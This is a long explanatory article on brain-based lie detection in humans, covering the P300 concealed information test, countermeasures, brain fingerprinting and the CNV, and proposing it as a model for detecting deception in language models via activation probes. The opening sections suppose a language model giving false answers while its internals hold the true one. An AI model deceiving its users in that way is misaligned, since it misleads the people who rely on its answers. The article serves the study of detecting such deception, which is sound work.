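# Brain-Based Lie Detection in Humans as a Model for Detecting Deception in Machines

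## What lies are, and what EEG and model activations record

Brain-based lie detection is the attempt to tell from a person's brain activity whether they are lying or hiding something they know. Psychologists have worked on it since the 1980s, mostly with electroencephalography (EEG), which records small voltages at the scalp. They look for markers, which are signals that differ, on average, between truthful and deceptive answers. More recently, researchers have begun working on a similar problem in language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. A model can output a false answer even though its internal computations contain the information needed for a true one, and researchers try to detect this by examining those computations.

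Research on lie detection in humans began several decades before the work on machines, and much of what it teaches is how markers of deception fail. Some of its lessons may not apply to machines, since a language model has no pulse to measure or scalp to record from, and philosophers disagree about whether it has beliefs to lie about.

### Why researchers turned to the brain

People are bad at spotting lies unaided. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo, 2006) pooled results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges and found that 54% of judgments were correct, where guessing gives 50%. The judges recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, so part of the problem is that people tend to believe what they hear. Practice doesn't seem to help, since professionals who assess credibility for a living do no better, according to *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (2011). Sitting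 face to face with the speaker doesn't seem to help either. In *The Electrocortical Signature of Successful and Unsuccessful Deception* (Wagner-Altendorf, van der Lugt and colleagues, 2020), one student answered yes or no to statements about themselves, truthfully or falsely, and another student sitting opposite judged whether they were lying. The judges were right 56.1% of the time.

The polygraph was the first widely used instrument for detecting lies. It records signs of bodily arousal, such as heart rate, blood pressure, breathing and skin conductivity, while an examiner asks questions and infers from these signs whether the answers are true. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) drew on 57 studies, most of them of modest quality, and concluded that polygraph tests about a specific incident separate lies from truths well above chance but well below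 perfection. The council traced the weakness to the signal itself. Fear of being judged guilty raises the pulse, but an innocent person can feel that fear too, particularly if the examiner already believes they are guilty. Better instruments would not fix this, because they would still measure arousal and not its cause.

Researchers hoped that recording the brain would give a signal closer to the mental work of lying, but in 2003 the council found that no alternative had yet outperformed the polygraph. A brain response can also have several causes, so for every marker we need to ask what else produces it.

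### Lies, misleading truths, secrets and mistakes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of a lie as a statement that the speaker believes is false and makes to another person with the intention that this person believe it. The statement does not have to be false.

Many false statements are therefore not lies. An actor who announces on stage that he is the Prince of Denmark says something false, but he is not lying. If George tells Hillary that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction and wrongly believes it, he has made an honest mistake. If Sophie has homework and tells Nicole that she has none, she is lying, even if Nicole sees through it. A lie can also turn out to be true by accident. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, the prisoner Pablo Ibbieta tells his captors that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery,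 which he thinks is false. The comrade happens to be there, and the guards catch him.

To deceive someone is to cause them to hold a false belief on purpose, by any means. Unlike lying, deception has to succeed, and it can be done with a true statement. For example, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary answers that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for two weeks. Her answer is true, but it leads John to believe that she hasn't seen Valentino, when she had a date with him the night before.

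Concealment means hiding that one knows something, with or without saying anything false. A burglar who knows that the stolen object was a silver ring conceals that knowledge by not mentioning it in an interview. Philosophers disagree about whether keeping someone ignorant is a form of deception. On the stricter view, deceiving someone requires causing a false belief, such as that Riga is the capital of Estonia, rather than just leaving them not knowing what the capital is.

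These differences determine what a detector can catch. A fact-checker who compares statements with the world would flag George and the actor but pass Ibbieta and Mary. A detector that responds to a mismatch between what speakers say and what they believe would correctly flag Ibbieta and pass George. It would also pass Mary, because she believes everything she says, and it might well flag the actor. The burglar has made no statement to check. A test of whether he recognises the ring could flag him, but it would equally flag a bystander who saw the ring and has nothing to hide.

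The intention to deceive is the most contested part of the definition of lying. Some philosophers hold that a guilty witness who denies the crime despite overwhelming evidence is lying even if he expects nobody to believe him. In many laboratory studies, the experimenter tells participants when to answer falsely, so they know their false answers mislead no one. These answers are hardly lies under the traditional definition, which requires an intention to deceive. The speakers in the study by Wagner-Altendorf and colleagues came closer to lying, because they were trying to convince a partner who did not know the truth, and they believed their payment depended on succeeding.

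### What EEG records

Steven Luck explains in *Applied Event-Related Potential Data Analysis* (2022) that a metal disc on the scalp can pick up voltages from thousands of brain processes at once. His earlier textbook chapter, *An Introduction to Event-Related Potentials and Their Neural Origins*, describes how these voltages arise. When a neuron receives a chemical signal from another, current flows into one part of the cell and out of another, so the cell acts like a tiny battery for tens or hundreds of milliseconds. One cell's voltage is far too weak to register at the scalp. Thousands or millions of cells have to lie in parallel and receive the same kind of input at about the same time for their voltages to add up to a measurable signal. Certain cells in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, meet these conditions. The brief electrical spikes that neurons send along their fibres mostly cancel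 one another out, so EEG misses them.

The response to a single event is small, from 1 to 20 millionths of a volt (microvolts) according to *Neural Correlates of Burnout Syndrome Based on Electroencephalography (EEG)*, and unrelated activity swamps it. Researchers therefore repeat the event many times and average. Suppose the recording on trial *i* is

x<sub>i</sub>(t) = s(t) + n<sub>i</sub>(t),

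where s(t) is a response that recurs on every trial and n<sub>i</sub>(t) is noise that varies from trial to trial. Averaging N trials leaves s(t) unchanged and shrinks the typical size of the noise by a factor of √N. With noise of 10 microvolts, 100 trials bring it down to 1 microvolt, at which point an effect of 2 or 3 microvolts becomes visible. The averaged response is the event-related potential (ERP).

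In Wagner-Altendorf and colleagues' EEG experiment, each speaker wore a cap of electrodes and heard instructions through an earphone to lie or tell the truth in the next answer. Each person received 160 instructions of each kind. The researchers cut the recording into pieces that ran from 100 milliseconds before each instruction to about two and a half seconds after it. They removed the traces of eye movements, discarded pieces with other disturbances, and subtracted the voltage just before the instruction as a baseline. They then averaged the remaining pieces for each person and condition, and finally across people. The averages for lies and truths did not differ significantly in the time window they analysed.

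An ERP is an average over many trials, but outside the laboratory a person may tell a given lie only once. Luck writes that an ERP usually requires fifty, a hundred or even a thousand trials per condition, so an examiner has to ask the examinee about the same matter repeatedly, and the fiftieth denial may not involve the same mental work as the first. The arithmetic above also assumes that the response arrives at the same moment in every trial. If its timing varies, the averaged peak is lower and wider. Waveforms also vary a great deal between people. A court or an employer is concerned with one person, but the group average that papers usually print can look clean while fitting few of the individuals behind it.

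EEG loses more information between the brain and the electrode. The skull resists current, so voltages spread sideways, and activity in one region can show up at a distant part of the scalp. Each electrode picks up the sum of many sources. Physicists have known since the 1850s that infinitely many arrangements of sources could produce the same scalp pattern, so the pattern alone can't identify its sources. EEG does preserve timing, to within about a millisecond. Researchers can often tell when two conditions begin to differ without being able to tell where in the brain the difference arises. Working out what the difference means for the person's thinking takes further inference.

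### Working memory

Several proposed markers are based on the idea that lying takes more mental work than telling the truth, and in particular more working memory, the limited store that holds and transforms information for a few seconds during a task, as when someone repeats a telephone number backwards. Its contents last about 15 to 20 seconds without rehearsal. *Expanded taxonomies of human memory* gives its capacity as roughly three to five chunks, a chunk being whatever a person treats as one unit. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* describes a continuing dispute over whether the store has a fixed number of slots or a shared resource divided among the items. Storage and processing also seem to compete, and *Assessing the involvement of long-term memory in working memory* describes how capacity drops quickly as a simultaneous task becomes harder. A liar may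 have to keep the true answer out of the reply, put together a false one, and check it against an earlier story, which should leave less capacity for anything else. But a truthful person who struggles to recall a date also fills working memory, and a liar with a rehearsed story may use little of it.

### Tokens and activations

A language model works on numbers. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each one with a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. At each layer the model updates the vector at every token position in two steps: it mixes in information from the vectors at earlier positions, and it transforms the result at each position separately. In simplified form,

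h<sub>l+1</sub> = h<sub>l</sub> + update<sub>l</sub>,

where h<sub>l</sub> is the vector at one position on entering layer *l*, and the update depends on that vector and on those before it. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one, appends it to the text, and the process starts again for the next token. Many current models generate reasoning tokens first, intermediate steps written out as text, before they arrive at an answer.

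Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes text. To read them, a researcher with a copy of the model runs a text through it and saves the vectors at chosen layers and positions. A model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers produces about 13 million numbers for a text of 100 tokens, counting only one vector per layer and position. The researcher can record every one of them, run the same text again and get the same values apart from rounding, or change one word and see exactly which values move. Psychologists cannot do this with a person, whose brain activity EEG records only from outside the skull. Someone who uses the model only through a chat window usually sees just the text.

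Model activations therefore largely avoid the measurement problem that dominates EEG, but they are still hard to interpret. The 4,096 numbers are unlabeled, and no single number necessarily represents "true" or "lie". A common approach is to train an activation probe, a simple classifier that takes a vector and predicts a label such as honest or deceptive. If the probe succeeds, the vector contains information that correlates with the label in the examples used. That information may not concern deception, because the honest and deceptive examples may also differ in topic or wording, much as a guilty and an innocent examinee may differ in how frightened they are.

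### Measuring how well a marker works

Studies of brains and studies of models can report their results on the same scales. The effect size d is the distance between two group averages in units of the spread within the groups:

d = (mean of deceptive cases − mean of honest cases) / standard deviation.

A d of 0 means the two groups have the same average, and a d of 1 means their averages are one standard deviation apart, though the groups still overlap heavily. The other scale, the AUC (area under the curve), is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive case scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

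One converts into the other if scores in both groups follow a bell curve of the same width. Take one score from each group and subtract. The difference has an average of d and a standard deviation of √2, both in units of the groups' own spread, and the AUC is the probability that this difference is positive:

AUC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Knappe, Ullsperger and Kirschner (2025), in *Decoding deception with the P300*, pooled 54 studies of the P300, a brain response to rare or meaningful items, and arrived at d = 1.59 for telling people who know a hidden detail from people who don't. Dividing by √2 gives 1.12, and Φ(1.12) is about 0.87. The human judges in Bond and DePaulo's review called 47% of lies and 39% of truths deceptive, which on the same assumptions works out at a d of about 0.2 and an AUC of about 0.56.

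The share of correct verdicts depends on the threshold for calling someone a liar and on how many of the people tested are lying, so an AUC of 0.87 does not mean that 87% of verdicts are right. The National Research Council worked through a hypothetical agency with 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and a test with an accuracy index (the same quantity as AUC) of 0.90. With a threshold low enough to catch 8 of the spies, 1,598 loyal employees also fail, so only about one in 200 of those who fail is a spy. If the threshold is raised until only 39 loyal employees fail, 8 of the 10 spies pass.

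## Recognising hidden facts: the P300 and the concealed information test

In 1959 the psychologist David Lykken published a test that avoids a problem with the polygraph, which is that innocent people can appear deceptive because they are frightened. Questions about a murder may alarm an innocent suspect, but a suspect who doesn't know which weapon the killer used has no reason to respond more to that weapon than to five others. In a concealed information test (CIT), called the guilty knowledge test in older papers, the examiner presents one true detail of the crime, the key item, among several alternatives of the same kind. A person who is nervous throughout responds strongly to every item, so comparing the responses cancels out the effect of nervousness. A reliably larger response to the key item suggests that the person knows it.

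Lykken recorded skin conductance, which rises as the palms sweat. According to Rosenfeld (2019), in *P300 in detecting concealed information and deception*, that first test correctly identified 90% of the people who knew the details, with no false positives. Rosenfeld and other psychologists moved the method to EEG in the 1980s. They reasoned that sweating is an indirect sign of recognition and that the brain's response to the item might be more accurate.

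### One test from start to finish

In one of Rosenfeld's first experiments, each student pretended to steal one of ten items, such as a wristwatch, a portable radio or a $10 bill, from a lunch box and pocketed it. The student then watched a screen that showed the name of an item about every three seconds. Students were told to press "no" for every item, including the stolen one, except for a prearranged item, called the target, that had never been in the box. They could not tell when the target would come up, so they had to read every name.

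The P300 is a positive wave that appears about 300 to 800 milliseconds after an item that is rare or meaningful to the person. A thief recognises the stolen item, which appears rarely in the list, as different from the rest, while someone who stole nothing has no reason to single it out. Nine of the ten students showed a P300 to the stolen item and not to the others, although they had pressed "no" for every item. The experiment included no innocent students, so it couldn't show how often the method would wrongly identify an innocent person as guilty.

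Most laboratories now score the P300 with a peak-to-peak measure. In the averaged waveform for an item, software finds the 100-millisecond stretch with the highest average voltage between 300 and 800 milliseconds after the item appears. It then subtracts the lowest 100-millisecond average between 800 and 1,300 milliseconds. A peak of 8 microvolts followed by a dip to −3 gives a score of 11. Rosenfeld reports that this method is 25 to 35% more accurate than measuring the peak relative to the voltage before the item appeared, and other laboratories have confirmed the advantage. The depth of the dip partly reflects how steeply the P300 falls, so the score includes information beyond the peak's height.

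The examiner then has to decide about one person, whose average response to the key item may be larger by chance. The usual method is the bootstrap, which uses the person's own trials to estimate how much the averages could vary by chance. The computer draws a random set of key-item trials, with repeats allowed, and does the same with the trials for the alternatives. It averages each set and records which average has the larger P300. The computer repeats this 100 or 1,000 times, and if the key item has the larger P300 at least 90% of the time, the examiner concludes that the person knows the item.

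For someone who doesn't know the hidden fact, the key item should come out ahead in half of the draws on average, but the share varies between people. If the two kinds of item evoke the same response, any share from 0 to 100% is about equally likely, so roughly one such person in ten will pass the 90% mark by chance. This fits the few innocent groups that Rosenfeld describes, in which the rule flagged one of 11 people in a 2004 experiment and one of 12 in a 2011 experiment.

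### The odds of an ignorant person failing

An examiner can protect innocent people further by asking about several details. Suppose a test has five questions, about the weapon, the room, the stolen object and so on, and each question has one key item among six. Someone who knows nothing has a one-in-six chance of giving the largest response to the key item in any one question. The chance of doing so in all five is

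(1/6)<sup>5</sup> = 1/7,776.

This figure depends on three assumptions. First, the six items in each question must be equally striking to someone who knows nothing about the crime. If a pistol is listed among kitchen utensils and draws the largest response from one in three such people, and the other questions have the same fault, the chance of failing all five rises to 1 in 243. Second, multiplying the chances requires the questions to be independent, so that a fluke on one does not make a fluke on the next more likely. Third, the person must not have learned any of the details elsewhere. An innocent suspect who has read three of the five in a newspaper, and responds most to those three, has a 1 in 36 chance of failing the whole test.

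A rule this strict also misses people who know the facts. If a culprit has a 90% chance of responding most strongly to each key item, they will do so for all five in only 59% of tests. Requiring at least four out of five raises the detection rate to 92%, but the test then wrongly flags someone who doesn't know the facts about once in 300 tests.

Most P300 experiments lack this protection because they ask about a single detail and repeat it many times. In the tables in Knappe and colleagues' review, 43 of the 54 entries used one question. Repetition averages out electrical noise, but it doesn't protect an innocent person who finds the key item meaningful for another reason, such as a suspect whose sister has the same name as the victim. For a test with one question, the bootstrap's one-in-ten error rate is a better guide than 1 in 7,776.

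### Two ways of running the test

The lunch-box experiment used the three-stimulus protocol. The key item typically takes up about 15% of the trials, the target another 15%, and the alternatives the remaining 70%. The examinee has to check whether each item is the target while also, if guilty, recognising the key item. Other experiments had shown that a second task shrinks the P300, so Rosenfeld and colleagues suspected that checking for the target was weakening the P300 to the key item.

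The complex trial protocol, published in 2008, separates recognising the key item from the task of picking out a target. Either the key item or an alternative appears for 300 milliseconds, and the examinee presses the same button in both cases to acknowledge seeing it. Between 1.3 and 1.8 seconds later a string of digits appears, and the examinee presses one button for the target string and another for any other string. Surprise quizzes about the first item discourage people from ignoring it. Examiners look at the P300 that follows the first item, when the person has nothing to decide.

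### How well the test separates people

Early results looked close to perfect. In *The Truth Will Out*, Farwell and Donchin (1991) had 20 people each act out one of two spy scenarios and tested them on both, so that everyone was tested once with knowledge of the scenario and once without. The method left five of the 40 tests undecided and made no mistakes in the other 35. A second experiment, with four people who had been in minor trouble with the law, also produced no errors. Even if two tests of the same person are counted as independent, 35 correct decisions are still compatible with a true error rate of about 8%.

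Rosenfeld's more serious objection is that the participants had gone over the details before the test. The mock spies had rehearsed them with the experimenters until they knew them perfectly, and the four real offenders had already confessed and discussed the facts with parents, administrators or campus security. A burglar doesn't usually study the scene beforehand. Rosenfeld and a colleague tested students about cheating in exams without any rehearsal. The students filled in a confession, which they believed was private, only after the test. About 87% of the verdicts were right.

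Meijer, klein Selle and colleagues (2014), in *Memory detection with the Concealed Information Test*, compared the P300 with the older bodily measures across laboratory studies. The average effect size (d*, which is d with a small correction for sample size) was 1.89 for the P300, 1.55 for skin conductance, 1.11 for breathing and 0.89 for heart rate. But the P300 outperformed skin conductance only when the key items were personal facts, such as the examinee's own name, and had no advantage when they were details of a mock crime. This counts against the idea that a brain signal must be better than a skin signal, since investigators mostly want to ask about crimes.

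Knappe and colleagues' later and larger analysis found a lower average effect of 1.59, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.38 to 1.80. That interval describes the uncertainty about the average. The prediction interval, which estimates where the true effect in a new study would fall, runs from 0.31 to 2.87. These limits correspond to AUCs of 0.59, slightly better than guessing, and 0.98.

Some of that spread comes from the type of key item. Effect sizes averaged 1.95 for personal facts and 1.11 for mock-crime details (AUCs of about 0.92 and 0.78), although the gap became statistically uncertain once Knappe and colleagues accounted for protocol and countermeasures. How well people took in the details seems to matter too. In *Examining levels of processing using verbal & pictorial stimuli*, Funicelli, Salphati and colleagues (2023) varied how deeply participants processed the details of a mock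 theft and whether the test showed words or pictures. The study's four effect sizes in Knappe and colleagues' table range from 0.43 for words after shallow processing to 2.17 for pictures after deep processing.

The choice of studies also affects the average in both directions. Following Meijer and colleagues, Knappe and colleagues left out studies with perfect hit rates. There is a mathematical reason for this, since an AUC of exactly 1 corresponds to an infinite d, but it removes the test's best results and lowers the estimate. They also left out studies in which innocent participants had received information about the crime, or in which people only saw, planned or imagined a crime. These exclusions keep the comparison clean but remove some of the situations in which a real investigation would go wrong. The review covered only published articles and did not formally check for unpublished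 negative results, whose absence usually inflates an average.

The 54 "studies" are study conditions, and some share participants. For example, the same 16 innocent people serve as the comparison group for four conditions from one laboratory. If the analysis counted such conditions as separate evidence, the confidence interval is somewhat too narrow.

The table lists no innocent participants for 23 of the 54 entries, but researchers can simulate them. They first express each guilty person's response to the key item relative to that person's responses to all the items. Then they simulate an innocent person by drawing, say, seven random numbers from a bell curve, treating one as the response to the key item and scoring it in the same way. They calculate the AUC by comparing the real guilty scores with the simulated innocent ones.

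The simulation assumes that the key item means no more to an innocent person than any alternative. Leaks, coincidences and badly chosen items would make that assumption false. It seems to do little harm in the laboratory, where entries with real control groups averaged 1.61 and those without averaged 1.56. But the researchers had carefully kept the real controls ignorant of the key items, so we can infer little from the similar averages about suspects who may have learned details of the crime during a day with detectives.

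### Recognition without lying

Despite the name "lie detector", the CIT does not require anyone to lie. Verschuere, Rosenfeld and colleagues tested this in *The role of deception in P300 memory detection*, in which 34 volunteers saw their own names among other names. One group denied their names and the other acknowledged them truthfully. The P300 revealed the name in both groups. In Knappe and colleagues' table, the effect was 1.74 for those who lied, with 75% detected, and 1.11 for those who told the truth, with 44% detected.

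Lying may therefore enlarge the response, but it isn't necessary for it. The difference between the two groups is 0.63, and the standard errors in the table imply an uncertainty of about 0.56, so chance could explain it. A 2012 experiment by Rosenfeld's group found a difference in the same direction, with 2.65 in a deception condition and 1.19 in a control condition, though each had only ten people. Lying might enlarge the response because having to deny an item makes it more important to the person, or because the denial takes effort. Knappe and colleagues think both contribute to the P300 in these tests.

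The complex trial protocol does not require the examinee to lie. Guilty and innocent people alike press a button to acknowledge, truthfully, that they saw the item, and the P300 still distinguishes them. The test therefore detects knowledge that someone may be concealing. The examiner has to infer from other evidence whether they are concealing it and whether they know it because they are guilty.

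The P300 can reveal recognition in witnesses who have nothing to hide, like the bystander who saw the burglar's ring. In an experiment that Rosenfeld describes, participants watched a video of a laptop theft and later saw the faces of the culprit, the victim and five unfamiliar people. Their P300 responses identified the culprit in 79% of cases straight after the video and 83% an hour later.

Recognition itself is also a slightly generous description of the P300. Meijer, Ben-Shakhar and colleagues (2012), in *A comment on Farwell (2012)*, point out that any event that violates a person's expectations can evoke the wave, so there is no one-to-one link between the P300 and memory. The inference to memory comes from the design of the test, in which the alternatives match the key item in every respect except that it belongs to the crime. (The smaller P300 that some researchers find when people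 lie on instruction comes from a different kind of task.)

### Countermeasures

The test compares responses to the key item with responses to the alternatives, so examinees can spoil it by making the alternatives meaningful to themselves too. This often works in the three-stimulus protocol. The table shows the share of participants with concealed knowledge whom the test detected in several experiments. Most of the figures come from Rosenfeld's review, and those for the virtual crime and the last row come from Knappe and colleagues.

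| Protocol and key items | Source | No countermeasures | Countermeasures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-stimulus, mock theft | Rosenfeld | 9 of 11 | 2 of 11 |
| Three-stimulus, birth date | Rosenfeld | 12 of 13 | 6 of 12 |
| Three-stimulus, virtual crime | Knappe and colleagues | 47% | 11 to 27% |
| Complex trial, birth date | Rosenfeld | 11 of 12 | 10 of 11 |
| Complex trial, mock theft | Rosenfeld | 10 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
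| Complex trial, personal facts | Knappe and colleagues | 100% | 71 to 92% |

The virtual crime comes from *The role of psychophysiology in forensic assessments* (Mertens and Allen, 2008), whose participants committed it in virtual reality. The test detected fewer than half of them, even when they used no countermeasures, but it accused none of the innocent participants. Mertens and Allen conclude that a guilty verdict is probably right, while an innocent verdict is of no use to an investigator. Their detection rates support this. Suppose that half of the suspects know the details of the crime and that the test never accuses a suspect who doesn't. If the test detects 47% of those who know the details, a suspect it clears still has a 35% chance of knowing them. If knowing suspects use the most effective countermeasure, that chance rises to 47%, close to the 50% before the test. The reliability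 of a guilty verdict also depends on the proportion of people tested who are guilty, as in the National Research Council's example of the spies.

Knappe and colleagues estimated the same effect across studies with a regression, a formula that predicts each study's effect size from its features. For a mock crime in the three-stimulus protocol, the formula gives an effect size of 1.30 without countermeasures and 0.25 (1.30 − 1.05) with them, a fall in AUC from about 0.82 to 0.57. For the newer complex trial protocol, it gives 1.24 without countermeasures and 1.30 with them, so the newer protocol has no clear advantage unless people try to beat the test.

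That benefit is less certain than the formula makes it look. The 95% interval for the protection runs from 0.03 to 2.19. Only two entries in the table combine a mock crime, the complex trial protocol and countermeasures, and their effect sizes are 0.53 and 2.80. The table also codes one condition from 2004 as using the complex trial protocol, four years before the protocol was published.

Experiments suggest one reason the newer protocol resists countermeasures. *Countermeasure Mechanisms in a P300-Based Concealed Information Test* (Meixner and Rosenfeld, 2010) found that when people make an extra response to every alternative, the key item stands out as the only one without such a response, and its P300 grows. Countermeasures also slow people's answers, which can alert the examiner. In the mock-theft experiment with the complex trial protocol, people who used them took 300 to 800 milliseconds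 longer to press the button than in a baseline condition.

An independent group led by Gáspár Lukács confirmed in 2016 that detection stayed above 90% against the usual countermeasures, as long as the examiner knew which item was the key. The same group devised a new countermeasure that significantly lowered detection when the examiner didn't know. That weakness matters for tests meant to uncover a planned attack, where investigators have a list of possible cities or dates and use the suspect's brain response to identify the real one. In a mock version of such a test, in which participants used no countermeasures, Rosenfeld's group caught all 12 "terrorists" when it knew the plan and 10 of 12 when it had to rely on the largest response, with no false alarms among the controls.

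### Brain fingerprinting

Lawrence Farwell, who ran the 1991 spy experiment with Donchin, later developed and sold a version of the CIT called brain fingerprinting. It analyses a longer stretch of the recording, including a late negative wave, and Farwell calls the whole pattern the P300-MERMER. The software compares the shapes of the responses rather than the sizes of two P300s. It tests whether the response to the key items is more like the response to the targets, which everyone knows, or the response to the alternatives. A bootstrap score of 90% or more means the person has the information, a score of 30% or less means the person lacks it, and anything in between is inconclusive.

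Farwell's 2012 review reported 100% accuracy in a programme that he said covered over 200 cases. Meijer, Ben-Shakhar and colleagues, including Donchin, accused him of misrepresenting the evidence. They wrote that most of the listed studies were conference abstracts or talks, and that the review counted some participants more than once. They counted 30 people in the peer-reviewed evidence, with 48 correct decisions and six undecided tests. They also objected to Farwell's list of 20 "scientific standards", which he used to explain away studies with worse results even though his own 1991 experiment failed to meet three of them.

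Farwell and Richardson (2013), in *Brain fingerprinting*, replied that the standards simply describe the methods that work. They called those three standards helpful but not essential, and said that every study that substantially met the list had an error rate below 1%. They also argued that Rosenfeld's method can't positively clear anyone, because an innocent person's bootstrap score averages 50%, whereas theirs can show that a response matches the alternatives. Rosenfeld answers that the shape comparison fails when the key item and the target evoke P300s at different moments. In the 2004 mock theft, it detected six of 11 guilty people, while the simple difference in size detected nine. As new evidence, Farwell and Richardson cited Farwell, Richardson and Richardson (2012), *Brain fingerprinting field studies comparing P300-MERMER and P300 brainwave responses*, which reported 76 tests on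 real events and specialist knowledge with no errors. Some examinees stood to win $100,000 for beating the test.

Critics could always be told that they had broken one of the 20 standards, so only an outside group that followed them all could do much to settle the dispute. Afzali, Seren‐Grace and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of concealed knowledge via the ERP‐based technique Brain Fingerprinting*, did this in New Zealand, with leased equipment and testers whom Farwell had trained and certified. They tested students on memorable events from their own or another student's life, and the software classified 27 of 28 correctly. The one error was a false positive, a student who knew nothing about the event. In tests of 12 parolees on their own or one another's crimes, the software produced eight correct classifications, one false positive and three undecided results. Three more parolees dropped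 out because they could not control their blinking.

Two of the 37 decisions were wrong, which disproves the claim of perfect accuracy. The errors don't quite rule out an overall error rate of 1%, which would produce two or more errors in 37 decisions about one time in 20. But Farwell and Richardson had also predicted an error rate below 5% in every individual study, and among the parolees it was one in nine. The wrongly accused parolee agreed to further tests. The software gave another false positive for a second crime that he knew nothing about, and an inconclusive result for a crime he had committed. If some people repeatedly produce misleading recordings, errors are not independent, and multiplying the odds across questions underestimates how often false accusations occur.

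The method missed none of the 11 people who had the knowledge, but a sample that small is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 24%. Afzali and colleagues had also shown these participants a list of the key items before the test to make sure they would recognise them. An investigator could not do that with a suspect, and Rosenfeld's worry about rehearsal applies here too.

Brain fingerprinting has had little influence in court. Farwell reported that Terry Harrington, who had been convicted of murder in Iowa, lacked knowledge of the crime and had knowledge of his alibi. The district court upheld the conviction, but a higher court later overturned it on other evidence.

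### Details that leak, fade or never registered

A CIT can point to a culprit only if the key item is known to no one but the culprit and the police. Once a newspaper prints it, or a detective mentions it in an interview, an innocent suspect will recognise it too, and no refinement of the EEG can distinguish that recognition from the culprit's. Police therefore have to hold back several details from the start of an investigation and keep track of who has heard them. Rosenfeld notes that some agencies may resist the effort, and that for many crimes it is hard to find enough suitable details.

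The culprit must also have noticed the detail and still remember it. A burglar who grabbed a bag in the dark may never have seen its colour. In the laptop experiment, detection of the culprit's face fell from 83% an hour after the video to 58% a week later, and suspects often wait longer than that for a test. People can also remember details that were never there. Allen and Mertens (2009), in *Limitations to the detection of deception*, found that an ERP procedure was poor at separating true recollections from false ones, so a person who wrongly remembers a detail may respond much like someone who was there.

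Nearly all the evidence comes from healthy young adults, mostly students, in laboratories. Knappe and colleagues note that substance abuse, depression and cognitive impairment are common among people the police would want to test, and that these conditions can change the size and timing of the P300. None of the studies in their analysis tested suspects in a live investigation.

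## Preparing and giving a false answer: other EEG markers

A CIT can reveal what people know even if they never lie. To study false answers directly, psychologists usually tell people when to lie and compare the EEG with recordings made during truthful answers to the same kind of question. The comparison covers the second or two in which a person learns that they must lie, takes in the question and presses a button.

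### Getting ready to lie

When a signal warns people that they will soon have to respond to an event, the voltage over the front and middle of the scalp slowly becomes more negative until the event occurs. This change, called the contingent negative variation (CNV), reflects expectation and preparation. It is larger before rare events, important events and demanding tasks, whether or not anyone lies. Alpha power, the strength of brain rhythms between 8 and 13 cycles per second, tends to fall during the same interval. It is typically high in brain regions that are less active. Alpha power falls in motion-processing regions when people expect to judge a moving object, and in colour-processing regions when they expect to judge a colour.

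If lying takes extra preparation, both signals should change as soon as a person learns they will have to lie. Schnuerch, Schmuck and Gibbons (2024), in *Cortical oscillations and event‐related brain potentials during the preparation and execution*, tested this with 44 students in Bonn. On each trial, a cross on the screen turned yellow or blue for a second. One colour meant the student should sort the next word truthfully as furniture or clothing, and the other meant they should sort it falsely, for example by calling a jacket furniture. The word appeared half a second to a second after the colour vanished, so students knew whether to lie before they knew which button to press.

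The CNV was about 3 microvolts more negative after the lie colour than after the truth colour, and alpha power fell further. Students could not yet have been preparing a particular finger movement, so the difference must come from more general preparation. But only 80 of the 400 trials required a lie. The P300 to the colour averaged 6.3 microvolts for lies and −0.3 for truths, as expected when a rare signal appears among common ones. Rarity also enlarges the CNV, so it could account for much of the difference before the word. Schnuerch and colleagues acknowledge this and defend the design by noting that people lie less often than they tell the truth in everyday life. That defence is reasonable if the aim is to describe lying, but an examiner still could not tell a lie from an honest answer that was unusual.

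*Brain signals can reveal when a person is preparing* (Setionago, 2026) describes a later experiment by Emely Voltz with Schnuerch, Schmuck and Gibbons, published in *NeuroImage*, in which participants lied about themselves. A cue word such as "origin" or "address" announced the topic of each personal question two and a half seconds in advance. Each of the 32 participants had to lie about one category and answer truthfully about the rest. A participant assigned "origin", for instance, might have to answer "yes" to "Birth country = Germany?" despite being born elsewhere. The cue for the category they had to lie about again evoked stronger signs of attention and anticipation, and alpha power fell.

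The researchers then combined the three most informative measures to work out which category each person was lying about. They identified it correctly for 24 people and wrongly for one, and the result was inconclusive for seven. A quarter of the prompts required a lie, which implies four categories if each came up equally often. Guessing would then have been right for about eight of the 32 people.

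This result is better than a difference between group averages because it concerns individuals. However, every participant had a category to lie about, so the experiment doesn't show how the method would classify someone who answered everything truthfully. With one error in 25 decisions, the true error rate could be as high as about 18%. If the researchers chose the three best measures using the same 32 people, the method will probably be less accurate on new people.

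Besides requiring a lie, the assigned category was rarer than the other three combined, and the participant had to watch for it. This made it much like the key item in a CIT. Someone told to answer questions about "origin" truthfully but with the other hand might well produce similar signals.

When lies and truths are equally common, the CNV is a weaker marker. In *The cognitive mechanisms underlying deception* (Suchotzki, Crombez and colleagues, 2015), 20 students each planned two mock thefts, of a CD-ROM and a USB stick, carried out only one, and then answered questions about both. Each question began "Did you steal a …", then a letter told the student to lie or tell the truth, and the final word appeared a second and a half later. The CNV was slightly larger before lies, but the difference was just short of statistical significance. Three earlier studies had found a clearer difference.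 Suchotzki and colleagues point out that participants in those studies already had the information they needed to choose a button, so the wave may partly have reflected preparing to press it.

In the face-to-face experiment by Wagner-Altendorf and colleagues, the CNV was the wave that did not distinguish lies from truths. But it was smaller before statements the listener went on to believe than before statements the listener doubted, whether or not they were true. The researchers suggest that unconvincing statements took more mental work to prepare. If so, a detector based on the CNV would tend to miss the best liars and flag honest people who struggle to sound convincing. However, the evidence linking the CNV to being believed is thin. The result only just reached significance (p = 0.047), and the researchers chose the time window after seeing where the two averages diverged, which makes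 a chance difference more likely to pass the test.

### The N400 and the word "not"

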